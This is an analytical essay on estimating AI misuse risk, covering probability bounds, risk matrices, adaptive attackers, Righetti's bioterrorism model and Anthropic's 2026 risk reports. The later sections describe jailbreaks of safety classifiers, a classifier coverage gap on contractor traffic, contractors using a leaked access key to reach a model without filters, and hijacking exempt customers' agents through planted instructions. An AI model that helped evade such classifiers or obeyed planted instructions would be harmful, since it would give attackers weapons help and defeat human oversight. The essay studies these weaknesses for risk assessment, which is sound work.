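P(all three) = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two)

Suppose that, of 100 groups, ten include a trained specialist and can complete all three steps. Another 20 can do only the first step, and another 40 can do only the third. The success rates for the three steps are 30%, 10% and 50%, as before, but ten groups complete the attack. Among the 30 groups that pass the first step, a third also pass the second, and all of those pass the third. Multiplying the three rates gives 1.5%, which is too low by a factor of nearly seven, because groups that get through a hard step are more capable than the average group.

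There is a lower limit too. *Conditional Random Quantities and Compounds of Conditionals* (2013) gives both limits for two events with probabilities x and y:

max(x + y − 1, 0) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(x, y)

The lower limit on an attacker's chance of success is 100% minus the sum of the chances of failure at each step. If an attacker would succeed at three steps with probabilities of 90%, 95% and 80%, the chances of failure are 10%, 5% and 20%. These failures stop at most 35% of attacks, which happens when no two coincide, so at least 65% succeed. An attack with many steps can therefore still be likely to succeed if the attacker is good at all of them.

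A step is necessary only if there is no way round it. If a group could either make a material or steal it, and the probabilities of success are at most 10% and 5%, the limit for obtaining it is their sum, 15%. The 10% limit for the whole attack is for a single attempt, so a group that can try five times has a limit of 50%.

A better model changes the two results by different amounts. If it raises the limit on the second step from 10% to 40%, the limit on the whole attack rises only from 10% to 30%, because the first step's limit is 30%. The product, where it is valid, quadruples from 1.5% to 6%.

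### What a quiet record allows

The earlier limit of about 6% a year after fifty years without an attack comes from a short calculation. If the chance of an attack is p each year, independently of other years, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a long quiet period would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

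p ≈ 3/n

The last line uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is close when p is small. For 50 years, the approximation gives 6% and the exact answer is 5.8%. If the true chance were 6% or more, a record this quiet would occur at most about one time in twenty. This is not the same as a 95% probability that the true chance is below 6%.

The calculation also assumes that p stayed the same for all fifty years. Suppose a model that gives attackers much better advice came out two years ago. Only those two years are direct evidence about the new conditions, and they give an upper limit of 78% for p. (The shortcut gives an impossible 150%, because p is no longer small.) The other 48 years are still useful for the baseline risk, but the assessor needs a separate argument for how much the model could have multiplied it.

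The trials can be attempts instead of years. If 20 known groups tried to make a weapon and all failed, the upper limit on the success rate for similar groups is about 14%. Undiscovered failures would make the true limit lower, so leaving them out makes the estimate more cautious. Undiscovered successes are a much worse problem because they could make the estimate too low. A mass poisoning would probably be noticed, but a company may not notice for years that a government has copied its files, so a lack of known espionage is weak evidence that it is rare.

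### Adding up the types of actor

Expected harms add, and so do upper limits on them. If gangs cause at most $36 million in expected losses and lone amateurs at most $4 million, the two together cause at most $40 million. Limits on the probability of a successful attack can be added in the same way. If the limits are 2% a year for criminals, 1% for small groups and 0.5% for states, the chance that at least one of them succeeds in a given year is at most 3.5%. If the three were independent and exactly at their limits, the chance would be 3.47%, so for small probabilities the sum is only slightly higher than the exact figure.

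If each of the three limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%, so the total deserves only 85% confidence. To have 95% confidence in the total, the assessor needs about 98.3% confidence in each limit. Murray and colleagues describe the same difficulty in safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), where high confidence in the conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every supporting claim. They think their ranges and simulations largely avoid this problem, but that depends on modelling the links between the quantities correctly.

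The assessor may count an attack by a gang with government backing under both criminals and states, which makes the total too high but still valid as an upper limit. Omissions are a more serious problem because they can make the total too low. The 3.5% covers only the scenarios the assessor wrote for three types of actor, so the "other" line in the table needs its own limit or a plain statement that the total excludes it.

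### Working back from the decision

Sometimes the assessor can avoid estimating a probability by asking how large it would have to be to change the decision. A safeguard pays for itself if

reduction in annual probability × harm > annual cost

Suppose the safeguard costs $50 million a year and the harm would be $100 billion. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives $100 billion as the level of "severe harm" in OpenAI's safety framework. Dividing the cost by the harm gives 0.0005, so the safeguard is worth its cost if it cuts the annual probability of the harm by more than 0.05 percentage points. Cuts from 0.16% to 0.10% and from 5% to 4.9% would both be enough.

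If the safeguard would halve the risk, it is worth adopting whenever the risk is above 0.1% a year. Two experts who put the risk at 0.2% and 5% disagree by a factor of 25, but both should want the safeguard. An expert who puts it at 0.01% should not, at least on these grounds. Experts can then focus on whether the risk is above or below 0.1%.

An upper bound on the risk can show that a safeguard isn't worth adopting. If a safeguard must cut the annual risk by at least 0.05 percentage points to be worthwhile, and the risk is at most 0.04%, even a perfect safeguard falls short. Showing that a safeguard is worthwhile takes a lower bound or an estimate, because even with an upper bound of 6%, the true risk might be close to zero. The reduction also has to be in the total risk, so stopping attackers who then switch to another model doesn't count.

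### Words in place of numbers

Intelligence analysts usually give probabilities in words. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) explains that most of their judgements don't rest on quantitative data, so a figure like 55% would look too precise. To prevent misunderstanding, it sets out a "probability yardstick" that ties each term to an approximate range:

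| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts separately rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the quality of their information and reasoning and on how complex and changeable the subject is. "Unlikely, with low confidence" means that their best judgement is about 30% and that new information could easily change it. Under the professional standards from PHIA, the office of the UK's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, analysts should use the yardstick and explain any other probability language.

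The yardstick works well for questions such as whether a government is behind an attack, but it is too coarse for catastrophes. "Remote chance" covers both one in 25 and one in a million. For a harm of $100 billion, the first probability gives an expected loss of $4 billion and the second gives $100,000, so a reader told only that the chance is remote can't judge whether a $50 million safeguard is worthwhile. The UK's National Risk Register is more useful for catastrophes because its lowest band is below 0.2%.

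Probability words are also hard to combine. Suppose an attack has five steps and each is "likely", given success at the ones before. The chance that all five succeed is between 5% and 24%, so the attack as a whole is unlikely, and perhaps only a remote chance.

Ratings with no defined range are worse. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a January 2024 assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, used the yardstick to judge that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume of cyberattacks over the next two years. It rated how much AI would help attackers on a second scale, which runs from "minimal uplift" through "moderate uplift" and "uplift" to "significant uplift". The assessment ranks these terms but doesn't define them, so a reader can tell that "uplift" is more than "moderate uplift" but not whether it means 10% more victims or three times as many.

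AI developers' safety frameworks have the same weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises risk tolerances that rely on phrases like "significantly increase" and "meaningful risk" with no probabilities attached. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. A developer could hardly prove that an AI model meets such a limit, but somebody could at least say what evidence would show that it doesn't. Murray and colleagues make a similar point about predictions. If a risk model predicts ten times the damage and the damage doesn't change, people know to revise the model, but almost no result would refute a prediction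 that damage will rise "significantly".

### How a risk matrix can reverse a ranking

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high, and often a colour. Risk matrices are easy to read, and organisations use them for everything from highway construction to terrorism. Cox (2008) proved in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that they can rate smaller risks higher than larger ones.

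The simplest case is a grid with two rows and two columns. Let likelihood run from 0% to 100% a year and severity from nothing to $100 million, with each scale divided in the middle. A risk in the lower half of both scales is low, one in the upper half of both is high, and any other is medium. Now take three hazards:

| Hazard | Annual chance | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
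| A | 40% | $35 million | Low | $14 million |
| B | 70% | $5 million | Medium | $3.5 million |
| C | 5% | $70 million | Medium | $3.5 million |

Hazard A has the lowest rating and an expected loss four times as large as either of the others.

The same problem can arise across a whole range of hazards. Suppose that worse events are rarer, so that a hazard with severity s, measured as a fraction of $100 million, has an annual chance of 0.75 − s, as all three hazards do. The expected loss, as a fraction of $100 million, is then s × (0.75 − s). This equals 0.125 when s is 0.25 or 0.5, is higher in between, and is lower everywhere else. A hazard is rated low only if its severity and likelihood are both below 0.5, which happens when s is between 0.25 and 0.5. So every low-rated hazard on this line has a larger expected loss than every medium-rated one. Using the grid to judge which of a low and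 a medium hazard has the larger expected loss would therefore give the wrong answer every time, which is worse than tossing a coin and being right half the time.

The reversal needs a negative relationship between likelihood and severity, which is common in misuse, where small frauds are frequent and catastrophes are rare. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) looked for the reversal in Canadian data on 12 infections spread by blood transfusion. The correlation was strongly negative (−0.81), yet the medium-rated infections still carried more risk than the low-rated ones. They could produce a reversal only by adding invented data points that fitted the same pattern. They concluded that the practical problem was limited and that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them.

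This is somewhat reassuring, but their grid was much finer than Cox's, with six frequency bands that mostly covered a factor of ten each. Even then, the risks in its low category differed by a factor of 1,000. Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%.

For misuse, the worst drawback of a risk matrix may be that its ratings can't be added. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard's warning that no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one. An assessor who has only a colour for each type of actor can't calculate a bound on their combined risk. A matrix is fine as a summary if each cell also contains the ranges behind its rating and the assessor does the arithmetic with those ranges.

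### Attackers who respond to the estimate

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) assessed the risk of terrorist attacks with 28 biological agents. Its analysts adapted the event tree from nuclear safety. Their version was a diagram that branched at each stage of an attack, with a probability on every branch. Experts supplied the probabilities, including those for the terrorists' choices.

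Two years later, the National Research Council advised the government not to use the assessment for decisions until DHS had fixed it. The committee found mathematical errors and needless complexity, but its main objection was to how the assessment handled terrorists' choices. Terrorists watch defenders and look for weaknesses, so the committee said the probability that they will choose a particular attack should be "an output of analysis, not an input". A better model would specify the attacker's goals and options and calculate the attacker's response to each defence. The committee also argued that a first attack would change every assumption in the assessment, so analysts couldn't use the same figures to predict a second one. It still considered probability theory suited to the task.

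DHS commissioned a poll of seven risk experts about the method in general. Five agreed that probabilistic analysis and event trees are useful for terrorism, and the other two wanted to supplement them with further methods. The experts didn't necessarily know the 2006 assessment, so the poll does little to defend it. In an accompanying note, the analysts Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt argued that analysts can estimate attack probabilities based on current defences and reassess them when the defences change. They also thought that comparisons are easier than absolute figures, since experts who can't say how likely a radiological attack is may still agree that it is more likely than a nuclear one.

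Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that this doesn't go far enough. The defenders' ranking becomes wrong if attackers read it and avoid the attacks at the top. If attackers are unsure what will work and copy the top entry, the ranking turns out right only because they copied it, so a random list would have been just as accurate.

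Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts its deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts them to 200,000. An attacker who knows only these probabilities will choose B, so the defender should protect heavily against B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't, protecting heavily against B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the defences saves 576,000.

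Brown and Cox's assumptions also give the expected deaths in each case:

| What the attacker can find out first | Defend heavily against B | Defend lightly against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing decisive | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work, choosing A if both will | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox recommend "robust" decisions, which means choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. In this example, that option is splitting the defence, which leads to at most 144,000 expected deaths, compared with 342,000 for concentrating on B. Splitting is a sensible precaution, but it leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than concentrating on B if the attacker can learn nothing decisive. A defender who was 80% sure of that would do better on average by concentrating on B.

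An official who splits the defences without stating any probability is therefore acting as though the attacker has a fair chance of learning something useful. Likewise, anyone who rejects the $50 million safeguard because of its cost is acting as though it would cut the annual risk by less than 0.05 points. Probabilities affect the decision even if nobody writes them down, and writing them down lets other people challenge them. This is the best reply to those who want to leave them out, though it doesn't make any particular figure accurate.

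In Brown and Cox's second example, which uses invented records, type B attacks succeed more often than type A for both elite and ordinary attackers, but the combined figures make A look more dangerous. Elite attackers succeeded 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, and ordinary attackers 5% with A and 10% with B. Overall, though, 46% of type A attacks succeeded and only 11% of type B, because the elite attackers nearly always chose A and the ordinary ones nearly always chose B. If defenders strengthened their protection against A and pushed everyone towards B, each group's success rate would roughly double. An assessor who calculates success rates before separating attackers by capacity can make this mistake.

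In a further exchange, Brown and Cox insisted in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't allow for what terrorists know when the terrorists know more than the analysts do. They cited research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which experts' forecasts of political events were slightly less useful than random guesses. Righetti cites later work by Tetlock and others as evidence that careful forecasting shows promise even where there are few comparable past cases, but also notes that experts on nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions from similar models.

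This dispute affects bounds less than estimates, provided the bounds allow for an attacker who chooses well. Suppose three routes to the same harm have upper limits of 2%, 5% and 1% on the chance of success. An attacker who picks one route without further information has at most a 5% chance. An attacker who can find out which route will work succeeds whenever any of them would, so the chance is at most the sum of the limits, 8%. Averaging the three limits would assume that attackers choose at random.

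### Current proposals for AI

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to estimate the chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years, meaning something like more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They put it at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk if current trends continue. With practical countermeasures, their estimate for weapons and cyberattacks was still above 10%.

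These answers are hard to combine because the result depends on how the 18 catastrophes are related. If they would all happen together or not at all, the chance of at least one could be as low as 10%. If they were independent, it would be at least 85%. Adding their probabilities gives 180% or more, which sets no upper limit because no probability can exceed 100%. The survey is a useful sign of how worried experts are, but it covers AI as a whole, so it is not a basis for estimating how much risk one new model would add.

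Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, borrow the nuclear industry's approach but ask assessors to choose broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise probabilities. According to Murray and colleagues, the framework multiplies the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance of harm if someone misuses it. Multiplying them is valid because each probability is conditional on the earlier ones. But if each of the three is known only to within a factor of ten, the product is known only to within a factor of 1,000. An assessor can still compare the upper end of that range with a limit, but shouldn't report the middle as a measurement.

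A more basic objection is that nobody can assign probabilities to events they can't list. *Dark Speculation* cites the standard mathematical view that the events must be distinct and that somebody must be able to state them. It argues that this may not be possible for frontier AI, though it acknowledges that some probability theorists reject the standard view. The objection seems stronger as a practical point than as a mathematical one. "Any attack not on this list" is a well-defined event, so an assessor can give it a probability, but there is almost no evidence for choosing that probability.

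Murray and colleagues have gone furthest with full numerical models, which they built for cyberattacks. Righetti has built a six-parameter model of bioterrorism by lone attackers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes setting common misuse thresholds across companies based on expected harm, using benchmark scores as inputs to explicit risk models. It applies Murray and colleagues' method to cyberattacks and biological weapons, but finds the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a numerical threshold.

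## Individuals and small groups, and biological weapons

The untrained group of three in the table of actors wants to kill as many people as possible and lacks only the capacity to do so. To cause an epidemic, its members would have to work out how to make or obtain a known pathogen, succeed at the practical work, avoid detection for months, and release something that spread from person to person.

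### Anthropic's argument in February 2026

One argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covers individuals and small groups with limited resources, and only chemical and biological weapons that already exist. The company concluded that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from such attacks was "very low but not negligible".

Anthropic notes that people with modest resources sometimes attempt mass murder and that terrorists have used chemical and biological weapons, though these attacks have been rare and have caused limited casualties. Without estimating a probability from this record, it argues that even a modest increase in the risk would matter because the harm could be so large. It cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, counting lost health and lives as well as economic damage.

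Anthropic thinks a lack of knowledge and skill is a large part of what stops individuals and small groups from making biological weapons. Its assessment therefore leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons, for which it thinks getting materials is the harder problem, and gives priority to pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Chemical attackers would probably need many smaller attacks to do comparable damage, which would give the authorities a chance to notice. But if knowledge is a large part of the barrier, a model that explains things well removes much of it. Anthropic therefore separates its weaker models from its stronger ones. It argues that Claude Sonnet 4 and less capable models don't help enough to add much risk, even if an attacker had full access to them, but it doesn't make this argument for Claude Opus 4 or anything more capable.

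For the stronger models, the argument depends on how long an attacker would need help. Anthropic expects the work to take months, and expects a non-expert to need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to answer questions it would normally refuse. If the company is right, an attacker needs a jailbreak that keeps working throughout that time, for nearly every relevant question, without making the answers worse.

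The safeguards are designed to deny attackers that kind of sustained help. Classifiers, separate programs that read both the questions and the model's answers, block dangerous exchanges as they happen. Anthropic pays outsiders up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 people a month have been trying to find one. Contractors search criminal forums for jailbreaks and stolen access keys. Some customers can use the models without the classifiers, including one life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions, US officials with security clearances, and a few hundred other people.

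Anthropic gives the same rating to two risks, the risk its models add to that from other developers' models and the total risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The actual risk differs from both. Anthropic says widely known jailbreaks work on most current models that lack classifiers like Claude's, so an attacker who fails with Claude may succeed with another model.

### Which premises carry the weight

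The knowledge barrier supports the rating only for the weaker models. The company's trial and red-teaming had already found that the stronger ones helped substantially with planning, so their rating depends mostly on few people trying and on the classifiers stopping those who do. The fewer people try, the less reliable the classifiers need to be. An unreliable classifier might never encounter an attacker if only one capable person a decade would attempt this, but if hundreds would, even a classifier that stopped 95% of them would let several through.

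The assumption that an attacker would need months of help matters more than it first appears to, because it determines which classifier failures count as serious. It also has the least evidence of any premise. Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker might get a detailed plan in a single session and then carry it out alone, and it has no confident view on whether this would work. It responds that the classifiers also try to block short exchanges and that many jailbreaks seem to make the answers much worse, though its testing of this has been limited.

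In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) agrees with Anthropic that long conversations probably help attackers more than short ones. But he objects that an attacker may be stuck at only one or two points, so a single good answer could make the difference. This objection is strongest for people with some training, who may need help with one step and can do the rest. An assessor could accept Anthropic's premise for the untrained group of three but reject it for a disgruntled laboratory technician.

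### The revision of August 2026

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had stopped arguing that its best models might fall below CB-1, its threshold for known weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's documents, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain and then use a weapon with catastrophic potential. In 2025, Anthropic called its stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 "precautionary and provisional", according to Epoch AI. It says it treats the newer Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. Acting as if a model has crossed the threshold requires less evidence than showing that amateurs could complete an attack.

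Anthropic did not raise the rating as soon as it reached this view. *CB Threat Models* records that Anthropic thought an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had probably crossed the threshold, but still rated the risk "very low but not negligible". The two judgements are compatible if the low rating depends on the safeguards, since extra ability adds little risk behind a working filter.

In its second risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had not covered contractors' conversations with its models. AI companies pay large numbers of people, often through outside vendors, to talk to their models and judge the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the classifiers did not run on any of these conversations from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed them, until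 April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, the vast majority of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they produced roughly 133 million exchanges. The vendors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted these people, and many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", in Anthropic's words.

A software setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. The company's reviewers therefore saw no warnings, just as they would have if the classifiers had found nothing to flag. Anthropic had also said in February that it was giving less priority to offline monitoring, in which slower programs check conversations afterwards, because the results had not been useful enough. Such monitoring might have exposed the gap if it had covered the vendors' traffic.

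After finding the problem, the company had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming, and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

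This is fairly good evidence about the 62, and weaker evidence about the red-teaming transcripts. If staff read 30 of the 378 and found nothing concerning, as many as 34 of the 378 could still be concerning, at the usual 95% confidence level. This uncertainty matters because red-teamers can ask dangerous questions as part of their job, and Anthropic also concluded that an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor before April 2026 and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

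Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap in classifier coverage increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog rud.is, identifies the underlying assumption that an attacker would need repeated help over weeks. The claim that the classifiers are adequate when they run depends on the same assumption. If one short exchange can be enough, both claims become weaker.

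The company now rates the risk from known weapons as low but not negligible, according to thezvi. It also corrected the February rating from "very low" to "low", because that month's report had not considered the contractor platforms. It says that finding this gap implies an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". A few contractors on those platforms had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, which let them use Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers for about two weeks.

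A short calculation shows why undiscovered gaps matter so much. Suppose a classifier stops 99% of attackers when it is running, and there is a 5% chance that it isn't running on the route an attacker uses. The average share that gets through is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 6%

Making the classifier perfect would reduce this only to 5%, while cutting the chance of a gap from 5% to 1% would reduce it to about 2%. Bounties for jailbreaks mainly test whether people can defeat a classifier that is running. As thezvi notes, someone who claims to have got past the classifiers may well have avoided them rather than defeated them.

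An attacker might also exploit the exemptions by hijacking an exempt customer's AI agent, planting instructions in material the agent reads. According to rud.is's summary, Anthropic argues that if this worked reliably, people would already be doing it on a large scale to get free computing, and nobody seems to have managed it. This cleverly uses evidence from ordinary crime to bound a risk with no record of its own. But the lack of large-scale abuse is stronger evidence against a dependable method than against a single lucky success, so the argument also relies partly on the attacker needing repeated help.

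### Righetti's model

None of these ratings comes with a range, so a reader can't tell how much worse "low" is than "very low". Righetti built a model that allows a rough test. It covers only attacks in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. Its estimates draw on past cases of bioterrorism, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts.

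The model divides people into those with doctorates in laboratory biology, those with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. It then uses six parameters:

- A is the number of people of each type.
- L is the share who could make a virus in a laboratory.
- O accounts for people whom the authorities or other obstacles stop.
- R is the share of capable people who would try in a given year.
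- E is the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic.
- D is the number of deaths if it does.

The annual chance of an epidemic is E times the sum of A × L × O × R for the three types. Multiplying that chance by D gives the expected deaths per year.

Righetti compares a baseline with a future in which AI systems act as both a laboratory coach and an operations coach. AI would reach this point if a randomised trial found that it enabled a further 10% of STEM graduates to make a virus of a specified difficulty, and if an expert panel judged that it helped people produce "satisfactory" attack plans. In this table, an arrow marks a value that changes between the two scenarios:

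| Parameter | Biology doctorates | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O: see below | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| R: would try in a given year, per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

For all three types, E is 20% (with a range of 10% to 40%) and D is 2.5 million deaths (100,000 to 10 million).

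Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates, in a 2025 survey that the Forecasting Research Institute helped to run. The brackets hold 90% ranges:

| Estimate | Baseline | With both AI coaches |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
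| Annual chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

An annual chance of 0.15% means about one such epidemic every 670 years, and 1.0% means one every 100 years. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths a year at about $100 billion and concludes that they would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If AI also helped people identify dangerous viruses, the additional deaths would rise to 50,000 a year, with a range from 3,000 to nearly a million. All of these figures apply only if nobody adds safeguards.

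The reviewers' agreement is somewhat reassuring, but there were only eleven of them, and their estimates are not independent of Righetti's analysis because they were commenting on it. They also put the upper end of the AI scenario at 3.3% a year instead of 13%, which is a large difference for anyone who needs an upper bound.

The ranges in the two columns overlap heavily, but much of the uncertainty, such as whether an attack becomes an epidemic, raises or lowers both columns together. It largely cancels when the columns are compared, as the unknown number of extortion gangs does. The probability then rises roughly sevenfold in Righetti's estimates and roughly sixfold in the reviewers'. Those ratios depend on the assumed changes in ability and in willingness to try.

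### Checking the arithmetic

Righetti's summary table describes O as the percentage of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but the printed results fit better if O is the percentage who get through. Under the table's description, 33% of people with biology doctorates and 67% of the others get through, and the rounded inputs imply about 278,000 people who could carry out the work in the baseline. If O is the percentage who get through, the inputs imply about 152,000, which is closer to the printed figure of 89,000. In the AI scenario, the annual chance is 2.4% under the table's description and 1.4% under the other reading, compared with a printed figure of 1.05%. Neither reading reproduces the results exactly.

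Multiplying Righetti's printed inputs doesn't give the printed results, partly because the inputs are rounded. A value printed as 0.03 could be anything from 0.025 to 0.035. The larger reason is that the results are medians from a simulation that draws each quantity from a wide range. For example, multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750 deaths, but the printed figure is 2,000. A range from 100,000 to 10 million fits a lognormal distribution, a common shape with a long upper tail, with a median of 1 million and an average of about 2.7 million. The 2.5 million therefore looks like an average, and multiplying it by a median probability overstates the median number of deaths.

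This matters for decisions because expected deaths are an average across all the possibilities. If the simulated death figures are also lognormal, their averages are about four times their medians, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year in the baseline and 58,000 with the AI coaches. The averages exceed the medians because of the upper tail, where the evidence is weakest. Even so, a government that treats 14,000 as the expected loss would ignore much of what the model implies.

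### Who the risk comes from

The same inputs show how much each type of person contributes to the chance of an epidemic:

| Type | Baseline, if O means getting through | With AI coaches | Baseline, if O means stopped | With AI coaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology doctorates | 70% | 18% | 36% | 5% |
| STEM graduates | 23% | 63% | 48% | 73% |
| Everyone else | 8% | 19% | 16% | 22% |

On the better-fitting reading, people with biology doctorates make up 13% of those who could carry out the work today but account for 70% of the risk, because of the model's assumption that they are at least ten times as likely as the others to try. That higher likelihood presumably has more to do with their choice of weapon than with any greater wish to kill. With AI coaches, STEM graduates account for most of the risk on either reading, so on this model Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, which describes them, is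 aimed at the right group. But for now, a developer that worries only about novices could miss more dangerous users, and the cases that Anthropic reported blocking in September 2026 involved scientists, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026).

The model also assumes that AI makes people without biology doctorates twice as likely to try. If AI improved their ability but not their willingness, the rounded inputs would give an annual chance of about 0.8% instead of 1.4%. Nearly half of the increase therefore depends on how much more willing people become to try, which no laboratory trial can measure.

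For the untrained group of three, the model implies very poor odds. If its members could do no better than a typical person in the "everyone else" class, the chance that an attempt caused an epidemic would be about

0.1% × 33% × 20% ≈ 1 in 15,000

With AI coaches, the figure would be about 1 in 1,500. But a group that has already decided to try isn't typical. It might study for years or recruit a biologist, and the class average would then be much too low for that group.

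### What "very low" could mean

Suppose that one company's models would cause the whole increase in Righetti's AI scenario if they had no safeguards, and that the safeguards prevent 90% of it. The models would then add less than 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic, which most people would call very low. Using the medians, they would add about 1,200 expected deaths and $10 billion in losses each year. If the safeguards prevented 99% of the increase, the models would add about 120 expected deaths and $1 billion in losses each year. Anthropic's phrase "very low but not negligible" could describe either case.

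The company recognises the problem in principle. Its August report, which thezvi quotes, notes that a 1% annual chance of another event as damaging as Covid-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damages. With the $16 trillion estimate for the United States alone, even a 0.1% annual chance would mean $16 billion a year in expected damages. Ratings would be more informative if the company said whether they describe probability or expected harm, and gave the highest value it would call "very low".

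Righetti's figures also support Anthropic's view that the contractor gap probably did no harm. Even if all 50,000 contractors had been capable biologists, the model's highest rate of attempts, 0.3 per million, would imply only a 1.5% chance that one of them tried to make a virus in a given year. The calculation would not hold if attackers had known about the gap and applied for the jobs because of it.

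### The argument over lone attackers

Sceptics argue that hardly anyone has both the wish to cause an epidemic and the skill to do it. Righetti's baseline is mostly consistent with this view. Its rounded inputs imply that somebody who could make a virus and avoid being stopped would try about once in 115 years. The disagreement is about what happens when AI makes the skill more common. In Righetti's model, AI raises the number of people who could carry out the work from 89,000 to 981,000, so a scarcity of capable people no longer keeps the risk low. The model already accounts for the objection that most of these additional people have no interest in killing anyone, which is surely true. Even in the AI scenario, it assumes that no more than 0.06 per million of the capable STEM graduates try each year.

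A stronger sceptical argument is that reading instructions doesn't give people practical laboratory skills. The large laboratory trial of mid-2025 models supports this, because people with AI completed the main tasks no more often than people without it. Its results are hard to reconcile with a ten-point rise like the one in Righetti's threshold, at least for novices using those models. The leading models of late 2026 are much more capable. Anthropic treats its own as past CB-1, but that decision doesn't establish that they would produce such a rise.

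Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reply that safety assessments rely too heavily on hands-on knowledge as a barrier and may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. They also point to past efforts to write down the steps of laboratory work with viruses, which would turn some of the supposedly unwritten skill into text. The bomb case shows that a determined person can sometimes acquire practical skill alone, which refutes any assessment that assigns lone amateurs a probability of zero. But it is weak evidence of how often this happens, because people who try and give up rarely become case studies, and making explosives takes different skills from growing viruses.

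Experts have not settled the matter either. Righetti cites a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%, or about 13% a year. The annual figure is nearly 90 times Righetti's baseline, but the question also covered small attacks and non-biological weapons. Much of the apparent disagreement about "bioterrorism" may come from people using the word for different events.

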